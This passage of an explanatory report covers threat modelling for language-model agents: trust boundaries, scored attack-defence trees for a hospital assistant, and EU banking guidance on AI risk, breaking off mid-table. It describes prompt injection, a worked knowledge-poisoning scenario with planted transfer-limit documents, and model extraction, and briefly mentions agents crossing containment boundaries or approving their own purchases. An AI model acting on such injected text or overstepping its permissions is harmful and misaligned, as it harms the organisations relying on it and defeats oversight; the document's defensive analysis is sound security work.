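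The objection holds for a diagram that shows the agent as one circle, but it is much weaker if the analyst draws the parts of the runtime separately. The memory is then a data store, the dispatcher is a process, and the model is an entity external to the dispatcher, whose requests need checking. The OpenClaw researchers derived all five of their boundaries from STRIDE in roughly this way. *ASTRIDE* addresses the same difficulty by adding a category for attacks on agents, which would remind an analyst to consider prompt injection but wouldn't show which component should stop it.

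Even the better diagram doesn't fully answer the objection. The model's requests use the user's permissions, but their content may come from an airline or a README. The dispatcher therefore has to track both whose permission a request uses and whose text influenced it. The data flows can also change whenever a user installs a new tool, so a diagram drawn at the design stage soon goes out of date.

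Treating the model as an outside party also covers threats that can come from the model itself when nobody has attacked it. In 2026, agents under test crossed boundaries their developers had set to contain them. The Cloud Security Alliance compares a compromised agent to an insider with valid credentials, and Bishop Fox reports that some organisations start by assuming their own agents are insider threats.

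This assumption changes which controls are useful. A filter for malicious instructions in incoming text doesn't help if the model generates the request without any such instructions. A fixed limit on what the dispatcher will run works in both cases, because it doesn't depend on the reason for the request. In Bishop Fox's example, the booking agent can both read and change the approval database. With read-only access, it couldn't approve its own purchases, whether the attempt came from a misread date, an airline's hidden instruction or the model's own reasoning that approval was unnecessary. Read-only access wouldn't stop the agent from booking a bad flight that someone had approved.

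## A healthcare assistant: from a diagram to scored attack paths

The analyses of OpenClaw and the Model Context Protocol sorted threats by the part of the agent they affect. A real attack often needs several threats in sequence, and a sorted list doesn't show which sequences would do serious harm. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) joins threats into paths, scores each path, and calculates how much different defences would lower its score. The paper's example is an assistant that answers questions from patients and doctors using patient records and outside services.

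*Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2025) contains an earlier diagram of the assistant. A companion study by the same researchers, which assumes that flows within a trust boundary are secure, rates some of the assistant's risks on a simpler scale.

### The assistant and its eight boundaries

The design is based on openCHA, an open-source health agent. A user types a question into a web application, which passes it to the orchestrator, the software that coordinates the work. Inside the orchestrator, a task executor fetches the patient's records and, if needed, a translation or medical facts from outside services. A task planner turns these into a plan and a prompt for the language model. The planner and the model may exchange several messages before the user gets an answer. A store called the data pipeline keeps the intermediate results.

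The data flow diagram has 5 outside parties, 7 processes, 4 data stores, 33 data flows and 8 trust boundaries. STRIDE per element would give at least 163 candidate threats.

| Boundary | What is inside | What crosses it |
|---|---|---|
| User | Patients and doctors | Questions to the web application |
| Healthcare platform | The platform and its patient database | Requests for records |
| External resources | Translator, medical knowledge base, analysis models | Exchanges with the orchestrator |
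| Orchestrator | Task executor, task planner, data pipeline | Exchanges with almost every other part |
| LLM interaction | The language model | Prompts and answers |
| External communication | The outside repository that supplies the model | New versions of the model |
| Model management | Deployment process and model store | Data from the repository and the language model |
| Logging and metrics | Monitoring process and log store | Performance data from the language model |

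The number of threats to the language model depends on how the hospital obtains it. In this design, the hospital downloads and runs a ready-made model, so Nagaraja and Bahsi draw it as a process, which can face all six types of STRIDE threat. If the hospital rented the model through a programming interface, they would draw it as an outside party and consider only spoofing and repudiation.

Nagaraja and Bahsi generally leave components inside the same boundary out of the analysis because those components trust each other. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude a plausible attack in which the task executor could save a malicious instruction from an outside service to the data pipeline, where the task planner would later read it. Both flows are inside the orchestrator boundary. But Nagaraja and Bahsi don't apply the rule strictly. They list tampering as a threat to the data pipeline, and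 their later work includes poisoned memory and unchecked shared context.

### Three families of threat

Nagaraja and Bahsi divided the attacks on the assistant into three families:

- Conventional threats target the infrastructure, for example by stealing a password or intercepting traffic.
- Adversarial machine-learning threats target the model, for example by poisoning its training data or extracting its parameters.
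- Conversational threats manipulate the model through what it reads, mainly by prompt injection.

Different teams often handle the three families. Security engineers may know little about attacks on models, and data scientists may not know how an intruder moves through a network. But an attacker can combine all three. For example, they might intercept traffic to a translation service (conventional) to insert an instruction into the translated text (conversational). Some attacks on a model require its parameters, which the attacker may first have to steal from a server.

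The 2025 analysis left the risk of poisoned training data to be handled in contracts with the model's supplier, and assumed that the model's outputs were trustworthy. The 2026 studies allow for fine-tuning on the hospital's own data, which adds the risks of poisoning and of the model leaking patient records it has memorised. They still cover only harm that an attacker causes, so they omit wrong medical advice from a model that hasn't been attacked. The Berryville Institute would count such advice as a security risk.

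### From a list to a tree

An attack-defence tree has an attacker's goal at the root, the steps towards it below, and defences attached to the steps they hinder. Nagaraja and Bahsi draw one tree for each of three goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking patient records, and disrupting access to the records.

Each attack path consists of preconditions, execution and impact. Preconditions are what must already have gone wrong, execution is the attack itself, and impact is the harm that results when the attacker reaches the goal. For example, an attacker takes over a doctor's account (precondition) and uses it to give the model a malicious instruction (execution), and the model then recommends a dangerous drug (impact). The division also helps to sort defences, because stronger login checks make the precondition harder to meet, while a prompt filter makes the attack harder to execute.

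Three kinds of node combine the steps:

- At an OR node, any one step is enough. An attacker can reach the prompt through a stolen account or an infected computer.
- At an AND node, the attacker needs every step, in any order. In the companion study, Nagaraja and Bahsi say that poisoning the model requires access to the training data, a planned round of retraining and weak filtering of the data.
- At an ordered-AND node, the attacker needs every step in a fixed order. Every full path has one, because the preconditions must come before the execution.

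### Scoring a path

The scores come from version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the scale on which Microsoft and the US database disagreed about EchoLeak. Each step gets an exploitability score, which is higher the easier the step is:

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

| Factor | What it measures | Values |
|---|---|---|
| AV, attack vector | How close the attacker has to be | Anywhere on a network 0.85, neighbouring network 0.62, on the machine 0.55, physical contact 0.20 |
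| AC, attack complexity | Whether success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| PR, privileges required | What access the attacker must already have | None 0.85, ordinary user 0.62, administrator 0.27 |
| UI, user interaction | Whether someone else has to do something | No 0.85, yes 0.62 |

The highest possible score is 3.89, for a simple network attack that needs no account and no help from a user. An OR node takes the maximum of its steps' scores, because the attacker will choose the easiest step. AND and ordered-AND nodes take the minimum, because the attacker has to get past the hardest step.

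Nagaraja and Bahsi add impact only once, at the goal. Adding it at every step would count the same harm several times on a long path. *C*, *I* and *A* stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each is 0.56 if the loss is high and 0 if there is none.

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)]

The base score is impact plus exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place.

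In a small example, an attacker has two alternative ways in, which score 2.8 and 1.6. The preconditions take the higher score, 2.8. The execution step scores 2.1, so the path scores min(2.8, 2.1) = 2.1. The attack only exposes confidential data, so the impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. Adding the path score and the impact gives a total of 5.7.

The arithmetic is right, but the 2.1 conflicts with another of the paper's rules. Under that rule, the execution step takes the complexity of most of the ways in, and a tie counts as high. The example has one way in with low complexity and one with high, which is a tie, although the paper calls the example "tie-free". The execution step must therefore have high complexity. The two highest scores such a step can have are 2.22 and 1.62, so 2.1 is impossible. The base score should be 5.9 if the step scores 2.22, and 5.3 or less otherwise.

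The majority rule is also doubtful. Nagaraja and Bahsi reason that an attacker who got in by a difficult route will usually find the next step harder too. They call it "conservative" to count a tie as high complexity, but high complexity lowers the score and makes the system look safer. In another of their examples, an attacker has two equally easy ways in, and hardening one lowers the score of the execution step from 2.84 to 1.62, even though the other is still as easy to use.

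Listing more attacks can have the same effect. The prompt-injection path has four ways in with low complexity and one with high. If an analyst added three more with high complexity, low and high would tie and the base score would fall from 7.5 to 5.9, even though the attacker would have more options. It would be better to score each way in together with its own version of the execution step, then take the easiest complete path. None of the defence scores below depends on the majority rule.

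### Thirteen of fifteen paths score 7.5

Nagaraja and Bahsi scored five paths to interfering with medical procedures, three to leaking records and seven to disrupting access. Thirteen of the 15 have a base score of 7.5, which CVSS calls "high". The exceptions are intercepting a user's web session, at 5.9, and flooding the model with prompts, at 6.5. Interception scores lower because FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* gives it as an example of high complexity. (FIRST is the American non-profit that owns CVSS.)

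Earlier research had found that CVSS gives individual attacks on language models very similar scores. Nagaraja and Bahsi hoped that scoring whole paths would help, but it didn't for a system without defences. They attribute this to their choice of serious attacks that can be made over a network, and say the scores spread out once they add defences. They advise using the scores for comparison and the trees to see how equally scored paths differ.

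The OR rule also contributes, because a path reaches 7.5 if it has at least one very easy way in and one very easy way to carry out the attack. This becomes more likely as the analyst lists more possibilities.

The impact scores are also the same for all three paths, because each goal involves one high loss and no others. Interfering with treatment is a loss of integrity, leaking records is a loss of confidentiality, and disruption is a loss of availability. Each has an impact of 3.60, so a fatal misdiagnosis counts the same as a leaked record. FIRST says that CVSS leaves out some factors, including threats to life, so a hospital would have to add these itself.

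The trees are more useful for finding shared weaknesses, or choke points. Weak authentication appears as a precondition for all three goals, and missing rate limits appear as one for both leaks and disruption. An attacker who controls the prompt can alter treatment or obtain records. But fixing a shared weakness may not change the score. If the hospital fixed only authentication, six of the seven disruption paths would stay at 7.5, because an attacker could still use an unrestricted programming interface that is just as easy to reach.

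### Four packages of defences

Nagaraja and Bahsi represent a defence as a change to one or more of the four factors. For example, requiring two-factor login raises the privileges needed to hijack an account from ordinary user to administrator, which lowers that step's score from 2.84 to 1.23. The table shows the five ways to gain control of the prompt.

| Way in | Score | Defence | Score afterwards |
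|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked user account | 2.84 | Second login factor and short sessions | 0.71 |
| Hijacked user's computer | 3.89 | Tying each session to an approved device | 1.62 |
| Malicious user | 2.84 | Fewer permissions for each role | 1.23 |
| Stolen access key | 2.07 | Keys with narrower permissions | 0.90 |
| Intercepted web session | 2.22 | Stricter checks on encrypted connections | 1.62 |

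They then compare four packages for two of the paths to interfering with treatment: prompt injection and orchestration errors, where an attacker adds tasks, changes their order or poisons the orchestrator's memory. Cost runs from level 1 (a minor change by one engineer) to level 4 (a programme across the whole organisation).

| Package | Prompt injection: base score | Cost level | Orchestration errors: base score | Cost level |
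|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defences | 7.5 | – | 7.5 | – |
| Harden the main preconditions | 6.5 | 3 | 6.5 | 2–4 |
| Harden all preconditions | 5.3 | 2–3 | 5.3 | 3–4 |
| Harden execution only | 5.9 | 1–3 | 5.3 | 2–4 |
| Harden both | 5.3 | 2–4 | 5.3 | 3–4 |

Hardening only the most exposed entry point achieves little, because the attacker can switch to another. For prompt injection, hardening all five entry points lowers the score the most, and adding human approval for important actions, at cost level 4, doesn't lower it further. For orchestration errors, controls on execution work as well as hardening every precondition. These controls include a list of permitted tasks, checks on task order, and signatures on data passed between stages.

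The costs are hard to use because they give the range across individual defences, not the cost of the whole package. Hardening all preconditions of prompt injection takes six defences and has a cost of "2–3", while hardening one takes a single defence and has a cost of "3". Readers therefore can't tell which package reduces exploitability most per unit of cost, which is the study's own question. They also can't tell whether a package is worth buying, as they could with methods that estimate losses in money.

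The reductions are uncertain too, because complexity has only two values, so a filter counts the same whether it stops a tenth of attacks or nearly all of them. Putting outside text in separately marked fields is one of the cheapest defences, at level 1, and would alone lower the prompt-injection path's score to 5.9. But a language model can still follow instructions in those fields, so a hospital shouldn't accept that reduction without testing.

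Logging, alerts and regular replacement of keys don't change the score. Nagaraja and Bahsi reason that these controls help a hospital notice and limit an attack but don't make it harder for an attack to succeed once, which is consistent with what exploitability means. A hospital that chose its defences by score alone would leave out these controls, which Nagaraja and Bahsi recommend separately.

### Scores from other people's software

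A hospital has no record of flaws in a system it hasn't built yet. For each step, Nagaraja and Bahsi therefore chose a similar published flaw in existing software and reused that flaw's exploitability factors. If several flaws fitted, they took the easiest to exploit. If none did, they adapted the closest they could find. They prefer this method to DREAD or invented likelihoods, which they argue would give vague numbers, because its values are standardised and come from real flaws.

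Choosing which flaw's published values to use is a judgement, and a single choice can determine the result. Hijacking a user's computer scores 3.89 because the borrowed flaws need no action from the user. In the 2025 threat model, however, this step is malware or phishing, and phishing works only if someone responds. With user interaction set to "yes", the step scores 2.84, the same as hijacking an account. The whole path's initial score is then 6.5 instead of 7.5, and hardening the user's computer no longer lowers it.

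CVSS also fits some steps poorly. A malicious user is a person with an account, not a software flaw. Leakage of training data depends mainly on whether the model has memorised any records. None of the four factors measures this, so Nagaraja and Bahsi assume that it has. Flooding a model with prompts had no official version 3.1 score when they wrote, so they derived one. They suggest moving to CVSS version 4.0, which describes an attack's requirements in more detail.

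Exploitability is also a weak substitute for likelihood. FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) warns that CVSS measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk. A weakness is scored as if the attacker had already found it, without regard to how many people would want to exploit it.

### The same paths on a simpler scale

In the companion study, Nagaraja and Bahsi instead rated likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two ratings. They did this only for interference with medical procedures, which they divided into four risks. Misdiagnosis of a critical illness scored 4 × 5 = 20, wrong medication advice 4 × 4 = 16, unauthorised procedures 3 × 4 = 12, and mixing up patients' information 3 × 3 = 9.

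An attack's likelihood depends on how much medical or organisational knowledge it requires and how technically difficult it is. Prompt injection is the most likely path because someone can write a harmful instruction without knowing any medicine.

| Path | Likelihood in the companion study | CVSS-based score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 4 | 7.5 |
| Poor handling of model sessions | 3–4 | 7.5 |
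| Interception of the web session | 3 | 5.9 |
| Orchestration errors | 2–3 | 7.5 |
| Model tampering | 2–3 | 7.5 |

The companion study rates interception at least as likely as orchestration errors and model tampering, but CVSS puts it below both. The main reason is that an attacker needs detailed knowledge of how the hospital works, and often an insider's access, to change the orchestrator's tasks usefully, whereas CVSS assumes that the attacker already understands the target.

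The companion study's ratings seem more useful than CVSS scores for deciding what to fix first. They distinguish between risks that CVSS can't tell apart, and a doctor could challenge the reasons for them. However, they rest entirely on the judgement of Nagaraja and Bahsi, who had not yet checked them with healthcare or security experts. CVSS is better for comparing defences, because each defence has to change a named factor by a fixed amount.

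### Is a path only as hard as its hardest step?

Under the minimum rule, a path with one difficult step scores the same as a path with five equally difficult steps, even though five would usually stop more attackers. Adding human approval therefore does not improve the score of the package that hardens every precondition of prompt injection. Nagaraja and Bahsi see this as an advantage, because the rule identifies the step that limits the attacker and discourages "double-paying" for further defences. But this holds only if the first defence works as expected; if that defence fails, the hospital depends on the one that seemed redundant under the rule.

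FIRST has a different rule for chains of flaws, which uses the least restrictive exploitability score. In its example, one flaw lets an outsider run code on a machine, and a second lets someone with ordinary access take full control. The first flaw has an exploitability score of 2.84 and the second 1.83. FIRST uses 2.84 because exploiting the first flaw gives the attacker the access needed to exploit the second. The chain's base score is therefore 8.8, whereas the minimum rule would give 7.8.

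FIRST's rule makes sense when one step supplies what the next one needs. It works badly for comparing defences, because the prompt-injection path would stay at 7.5 however strong the controls on execution were, as long as one way in remained easy. The minimum rule is better for that purpose, provided the analyst remembers that it does not count a second line of defence.

### Indirect prompt injection needs a different way in

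A more serious problem is that the tree for prompt injection requires an attacker to use one of the five ways in before either direct or indirect injection. This is right for direct injection, where the attacker sends the instruction as a user. But in indirect injection, the instruction is in something the assistant reads, such as an entry in the medical knowledge base. The attacker may never touch a user's account, computer or connection, as in EchoLeak, which needed only an email.

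Nagaraja and Bahsi's companion study gives a more accurate precondition for indirect injection, which is that the system uses outside sources without cleaning them. If anyone can add text to such a source, hardening all five entry points leaves the indirect route at 3.89, and the base score stays at 7.5 instead of falling to 5.3. Controls on execution still lower the base score to 5.9. A hospital that uses only a carefully edited knowledge base would be less exposed, but attackers would then go through its editors and suppliers, so the tree should include them.

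### One security domain

CVSS also includes a "scope" metric for whether an attack crosses a trust boundary, and the two ratings of EchoLeak differed on it. The diagram of the healthcare assistant has eight trust boundaries, but Nagaraja and Bahsi set scope to "unchanged" for every path because all three goals lie within the assistant's own security domain. They leave out attacks that spread to other systems.

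FIRST would support them if the patient database served only the assistant, because it counts such a database as part of the application. But a hospital's record system normally serves many other programs, so an attack through the assistant could affect a system with its own access rules, which would be a change of scope.

NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* give a different formula for that case, in which *S* is the part of the impact formula in square brackets:

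Impact = 7.52 × (*S* − 0.029) − 3.25 × (*S* − 0.02)¹⁵

The base score is then 1.08 times the sum of impact and exploitability, again capped and rounded up. *CVSS v3.1 Risk Calculator* also lists higher weights for privileges, which rise from 0.62 to 0.68 for an ordinary user and from 0.27 to 0.50 for an administrator. Defences that require more privileges therefore reduce the score less.

The table shows the prompt-injection packages recalculated with the same defences. The middle column shows the results if anyone can plant text in an outside source, and the last column shows the results if only the scope changes.

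| Package | Published score | Indirect injection needs none of the five ways in | Scope changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added defences | 7.5 | 7.5 | 8.6 |
| Harden the main precondition | 6.5 | 7.5 | 7.7 |
| Harden all preconditions | 5.3 | 7.5 | 6.8 |
| Harden execution only | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.8 |
| Harden both | 5.3 | 5.3 | 6.1 |

In the published scores, hardening every precondition works better than controls on execution. It loses that advantage if scope changes, and does much worse if indirect injection has a separate entry route. Controls on execution are therefore the better place to start, as long as tests show that they work. Human approval also becomes worth considering, because with changed scope it lowers the result from 6.8 to 6.1, although it doesn't lower the published scores.

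## A bank's AI assistant under EU rules on ICT risk

Unlike the hospital in the last example, a bank in the European Union cannot decide entirely for itself how thoroughly to analyse its assistant, because the law requires it to record its ICT assets and manage the risks to them. That law is *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). It requires banks, insurers, investment firms and many other financial firms to withstand, respond to and recover from ICT disruptions, according to EUR-Lex's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*. From 1 January 2027, its rules on ICT risk management will also cover leasing, factoring and guarantee banks in Germany, as IT Finanzmagazin's *BaFin beerdigt die BAIT* (2026) reports.

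DORA has no separate rules for AI, so on 18 December 2025 Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, published guidance on applying it to AI systems. The guidance, *Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen* (2025), is non-binding and draws partly on conversations with firms. *BaFin Issues AI ICT Risk Guidance* (Werner, 2026) describes a 35-page English version, "Guidance on ICT Risks in the Use of AI at Financial Entities". This version apparently came out on 30 January 2026, the release date given in GRC Report's *BaFin Issues New Guidance on ICT Risks in the Use of AI*.

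The law firm Jones Day titled its summary of BaFin's guidance *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026), although BaFin states that the guidance sets no supervisory expectations. A bank can ignore BaFin's suggestions, but DORA is binding, so the bank can't leave AI out of its risk management.

### What DORA requires

The table sets DORA's main duties beside what BaFin suggests for AI.

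| Duty | What the firm has to do | What this involves for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Identify (Article 8) | List and classify its assets and find their weaknesses | Record training data, models, software libraries and hardware, including where the data came from and who is responsible for them |
| Protect (Article 9) | Control access and secure data and networks | Limit access to models and training data by role, and encrypt and sign models |
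| Detect (Article 10) | Notice unusual activity promptly | Log the system's decisions and model versions, and set thresholds for misbehaviour |
| Respond and recover (Articles 11 and 12) | Keep important services running, make backups and test the plans at least once a year | Back up models and datasets, and set recovery times |
| Manage suppliers (Articles 28 to 30) | Assess suppliers before signing, and plan how to leave those that support critical functions | Ask how the supplier will retrain the model, who its subcontractors are, and whether the firm can export its models and data |

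A technical standard, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024), provides much of the detail. The firm's management body has final responsibility for ICT risk, and the firm must report major incidents to its supervisor.

An assistant that only helps staff write, under full human supervision, needs fewer controls than an AI system in a critical function such as payments. Neither DORA nor BaFin requires a data flow diagram, but a bank that has to know where its training data came from, where it is stored and which suppliers handle it has already collected much of what a diagram would show.

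### The model as a software asset

BaFin defines an AI system as a combination of ICT assets and infrastructure that contains a complex mathematical model. The model is itself an ICT asset, specifically software.

This classification brings the model under rules that banks already follow. Retraining it is a software change, so someone independent has to review it, and the bank has to document its tests and be able to restore the old version. In the bank's fraud service, these rules would add the missing check on each new model before it scores payments.

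Treating a model as software works less well for inspection. BaFin suggests checking the source code of public models for backdoors and malicious code. This check can find a harmful program packaged with the model, but not a backdoor in the model's weights.

The list of assets can also go out of date without any decision by the bank. BaFin warns that ordinary software may call an outside AI model through a programming interface, so a program the bank bought as conventional software can become an AI system. Suppliers may also change a rented model without notice. In both cases, the bank's record would still show the system it approved.

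### The same assistant in three places

BaFin's case study is a language-model assistant that helps a financial firm's employees write texts, emails and presentations. Firms in the sector use language models mainly as assistants, according to BaFin's *Digitalisation*. The case study compares three places to run the model. Two of them involve a tenant, the part of a cloud provider's systems reserved for one customer.

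Suppose an employee asks the assistant to draft a reply to a customer who has fallen behind on a loan. The assistant's software finds the customer's email and the loan record, and sends both to the model with the request. The model returns a draft, which the employee edits and sends.

| Where the model runs | Where the loan record goes | Boundary it crosses | Main risk | Measures that BaFin suggests |
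|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's own hardware | To a model in the bank's data centre | None at the bank's edge | The bank lacks the skills to build, secure and update the system | Strict access control, regular checks of computing capacity |
| The bank's cloud tenant | To a model inside the tenant | Bank to cloud, but not the edge of the tenant | Dependence on the company behind the model | Models from several suppliers, early capacity planning |
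| Outside the tenant | To the model supplier's systems | The edge of the tenant | Confidential data reach the supplier | Contracts, limits on uploads, a filter for confidential input, access to less sensitive data only |

If the bank runs the assistant **on its own hardware**, it controls every asset and bears every risk of running them. BaFin treats a shortage of suitable staff as a strategic risk, especially with open-source models that the bank has to maintain itself. If the bank falls behind on updates, an attacker could use the assistant to enter internal systems or steal information about the model. The bank also can't add computing capacity without buying more machines.

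**In the bank's own tenant**, the request, the loan record and the draft move only within the bank's part of the cloud. BaFin considers dependence on the model's operator the main risk, unless the bank uses an open-source model. Using several suppliers reduces that dependence, but each extra model needs its own maintenance.

The case study gives less attention to the cloud provider, whose staff run the machines that host the tenant. Elsewhere in the guidance, BaFin tells firms to consider unauthorised flows of data to the provider. An analyst should therefore draw a trust boundary between the tenant and the provider's administrators, even though the assistant's ordinary data flows don't cross it.

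If the model runs **outside the tenant**, the loan record goes to another company. This usually happens when a bank rents a large model through a programming interface, and can also happen when standard software calls an assistant without the user's knowledge. The filter at the edge of the tenant has to stop confidential input, but this task needs the loan record. The bank can get round this with tokenisation, which BaFin suggests for sensitive data in general. The bank's software replaces the customer's name and account number with placeholders before sending the request, and puts them back into the draft. The supplier still sees the rest of the record, which may be enough to identify someone with unusual circumstances.

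BaFin also suggests showing employees the terms of use each time they open the assistant. This is a much weaker control because people soon click past a notice they see every day.

The three set-ups differ mainly in where data can leave. The incoming data is largely the same, since the customer's email is always written outside the bank. An attack like EchoLeak, in which an email contained instructions for an assistant to leak data, could begin as easily in the bank's own data centre as in the cloud. BaFin includes malicious prompts among the risks common to all three, but a reader who looked only at the comparison might conclude that a model on the bank's own hardware receives no untrusted data.

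BaFin runs its own assistant, RAGulator, in its own data centres, and employees use it to search, compare and summarise documents. BaFin receives thousands of documents a day, including prospectuses and audit reports, many of them written by or for the firms it supervises. A firm could, in principle, hide an instruction in a prospectus for the assistant to omit a particular risk from its summary. Hosting the assistant in-house keeps the summary confidential but doesn't stop the firm from influencing its contents.

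### Threats from data collection to deletion

BaFin follows the risks common to all three set-ups through the assistant's life cycle. When the bank collects data, the main danger is that the assistant processes material nobody approved for it. The bank therefore has to classify its data by confidentiality and let the assistant fetch only what the current user is allowed to see. Classification is a lot of work in a firm with decades of old files, and a document with the wrong label will pass every later check.

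During development, someone may poison the data used for fine-tuning or tamper with a ready-made model in a shared repository. BaFin recommends training only on checked company data and keeping old versions so that the bank can revert to one. This works only if the bank knows when the poisoning began. If bad records entered the training data six months ago, last month's model was trained on them too.

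If the assistant is poorly installed, its connections to the bank's other systems can give an attacker a way into them. BaFin suggests isolating the assistant, requiring a second login factor, and having the owner of each dataset approve the assistant's connection to it. The owner's approval is particularly useful because the owner is more likely than the project team to know what is in the files.

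Once the assistant is in use, BaFin identifies three routes for leaks:

- A prompt draws out confidential text that the model memorised during fine-tuning.
- A faulty or compromised assistant shows one employee data that only another may see.
- An attacker uses the model's programming interface to reach the systems connected to it.

To counter malicious prompts, including instructions hidden on web pages, BaFin suggests tools that explain the model's answers, staff training, and studying which prompts have which effects so that the bank can restrict them. These measures are weak against hidden instructions. Training would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the attack did not require the employee to open the email. BaFin's other suggestions are better suited, especially isolating the model and requiring a person to approve security-critical answers.

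BaFin's advice on maintenance conflicts with its advice on software changes. BaFin recommends automatic updates so that the bank closes security holes quickly, but DORA's standard requires tests and an independent review before a change. The bank can satisfy both by updating the surrounding software through a fast, tested process and holding back new versions of the model until the bank has tried them on its own tasks. It may not be able to hold back new versions of a rented model, so it has good reason to negotiate notice of changes before signing the contract.

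When the bank retires the assistant, it has to delete the assistant's data and conversation histories and block old accounts. BaFin suggests cryptographic wiping, which usually means destroying the keys to encrypted data so that nobody can read it. This works for files whose keys the bank controls, but it doesn't remove customer details that a fine-tuned model has learnt, so the bank has to delete that model as well. The bank depends on the supplier to delete any copies outside the bank's tenant.

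### Poisoned documents

Like Copilot, the bank's assistant may use retrieval-augmented generation to answer from a collection of documents. BaFin warns that an attacker can plant false material in that collection, which it calls knowledge poisoning. The assistant then gives a wrong answer because it retrieved false material, even though the model's weights are unchanged.

Suppose the bank's handbook requires a second employee to approve transfers above €10,000, and the assistant retrieves the five passages closest in meaning to each question. An attacker with access to a shared folder adds five short documents that give the limit as €100,000, each worded like a question that employees often ask. If all five rank above the handbook, the model doesn't receive the correct passage. The attacker needs only enough documents to fill the five places, even if the collection contains thousands of others.

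These documents contain no instructions, so a filter for prompt injection won't detect them. They take effect as soon as the software indexes them, whereas poisoned training data take effect only after the next round of training. But the documents are easier to remove, because the bank can look up which passages the assistant retrieved, delete the false ones and get correct answers again immediately.

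That repair can fail if the assistant's answers have spread. An employee may ask the assistant to write a guide to transfers, then save the guide in the same folder. The false limit is now in a document from a trusted colleague, and it will remain there after the bank deletes the original five. To undo the damage, the bank needs records of which documents the assistant helped to write and which sources it used.

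BaFin's remedy is to check and validate every document that the assistant can retrieve. This is realistic for a handbook with a named editor, but not for employees' mailboxes, where strangers can add material. A bank could keep the two collections separate and let the assistant answer questions about rules only from the handbook. BaFin places knowledge poisoning under model development and training, which could lead a bank to check the collection only once, before launch, even though the check has to continue for as long as anyone can add documents.

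### Can a bank judge poisoning without the mathematics?

BaFin's guidance doesn't cover the mathematical method behind a model, the data it uses, or how they are developed and validated, because the guidance deals only with ICT risk under DORA. DORA protects the integrity of data but has no rules for other aspects of data quality, such as accuracy, completeness and representativeness. For the same reason, BaFin doesn't treat a language model's confident false answers as directly an ICT risk.

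This limit is practical too, because ICT security staff are rarely the right people to judge a statistical method, and a single document on both subjects would be much longer. It also reduces overlap with the EU's AI Act, which has its own requirements for data and accuracy.

But a fraudster can poison the fraud service's next model by making genuine purchases. Every record is true and unaltered, so the data keep their integrity, but they are no longer representative, and DORA doesn't regulate that aspect of data quality. A bank that strictly followed the distinction between integrity and other aspects of data quality would therefore find no ICT risk in a successful attack on its model.

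An ICT analysis can still establish who is able to add to the training data, how much they can add and whether anyone checks it. But it can't show how much poisoned data it would take to change the model, and therefore how serious the threat is.

Model extraction raises the same difficulty. Suppose the fraud service returned its score and allowed each customer 50 queries a day. A customer could copy a logistic regression with 40 inputs in one day, but would need more than seven months to copy the small neural network that Tramèr and colleagues copied. The rate limit is an ordinary ICT control, but judging whether 50 queries a day is safe requires knowing the model.

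By contrast, the bank can judge the threat that someone steals the model file with little knowledge of the mathematics. It can do so from who has access to the file, how the file is protected and how quickly someone could move it off the network.

BaFin partly exceeds its own limit by recommending simulated poisoning and evasion attacks, monitoring for gradual changes in model performance, and checks for bias in data, all of which require some knowledge of the model. A bank should read the limit as describing what the guidance explains, because the bank's actual risks extend further. For each poisoning or extraction threat, the ICT team could record the entry point and the model's developers could estimate how many records or queries an attack would need, since the risk rating is mostly a guess without that estimate.

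Germany's information security office, the BSI, has published a set of tests that could help with this. d-fine's *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance* describes these tests as a systematic way to test AI systems in a sector where they must be secure, robust and transparent.

### Article 15 and the ETSI standard

Article 15 of the AI Act covers some of what BaFin leaves out. It requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and its fifth paragraph names data poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. These duties do not apply yet, because the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type.

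Even then, Article 15 will cover only part of a bank's AI. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, but the Act exempts fraud detection, and an assistant that drafts emails would not normally qualify either. BaFin already has a role in supervising AI more broadly. dpa-AFX's *Bafin überwacht KI-Einsatz in Banken und Versicherungen* (2026) reported in July that BaFin had begun to watch banks' and insurers' use of AI more closely under a European regulation.

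CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft standard to support Article 15, has the opposite scope to BaFin's guidance. It covers only security problems specific to AI and leaves conventional ICT infrastructure to other standards. The draft went out for comment in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists it as not yet harmonised. Harmonisation would let firms rely on it to show compliance with the Act.

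ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223, is already a finished European standard. ETSI, a European standards body, adopted it on 8 December 2025, and national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it as a national standard. Its 13 principles cover AI systems from design to disposal. They include an inventory of assets and the connections between them, and threat modelling that should address AI-specific attacks. For public training data, developers have to record the source and should note the address and time of collection, because they will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all.

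ETSI's standard limits data poisoning to training data, while CEN-CENELEC's also includes data that a system retrieves while in use. A bank that used ETSI's definition for its list of threats would need a separate entry for the false documents about transfer limits.

### A security product under the Cyber Resilience Act

DORA applies to firms that use technology, while the EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies mainly to manufacturers of products with digital elements, including software. Manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since September 2026, and the Act's main security requirements will apply from December 2027. *Preparing an AI-Augmented SIEM for the EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes how Clone Systems, a security company in Cyprus, prepared one of its products for the Act.

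The product, SEUXDR, collects logs from customers' computers and looks for signs of an attack. When it raises an alert, a language model can choose a response, and small programs on the customers' computers carry it out. The team divided the product into four components and linked the threats facing each one to duties in the Act.

| Component | Threats | Legal duty |
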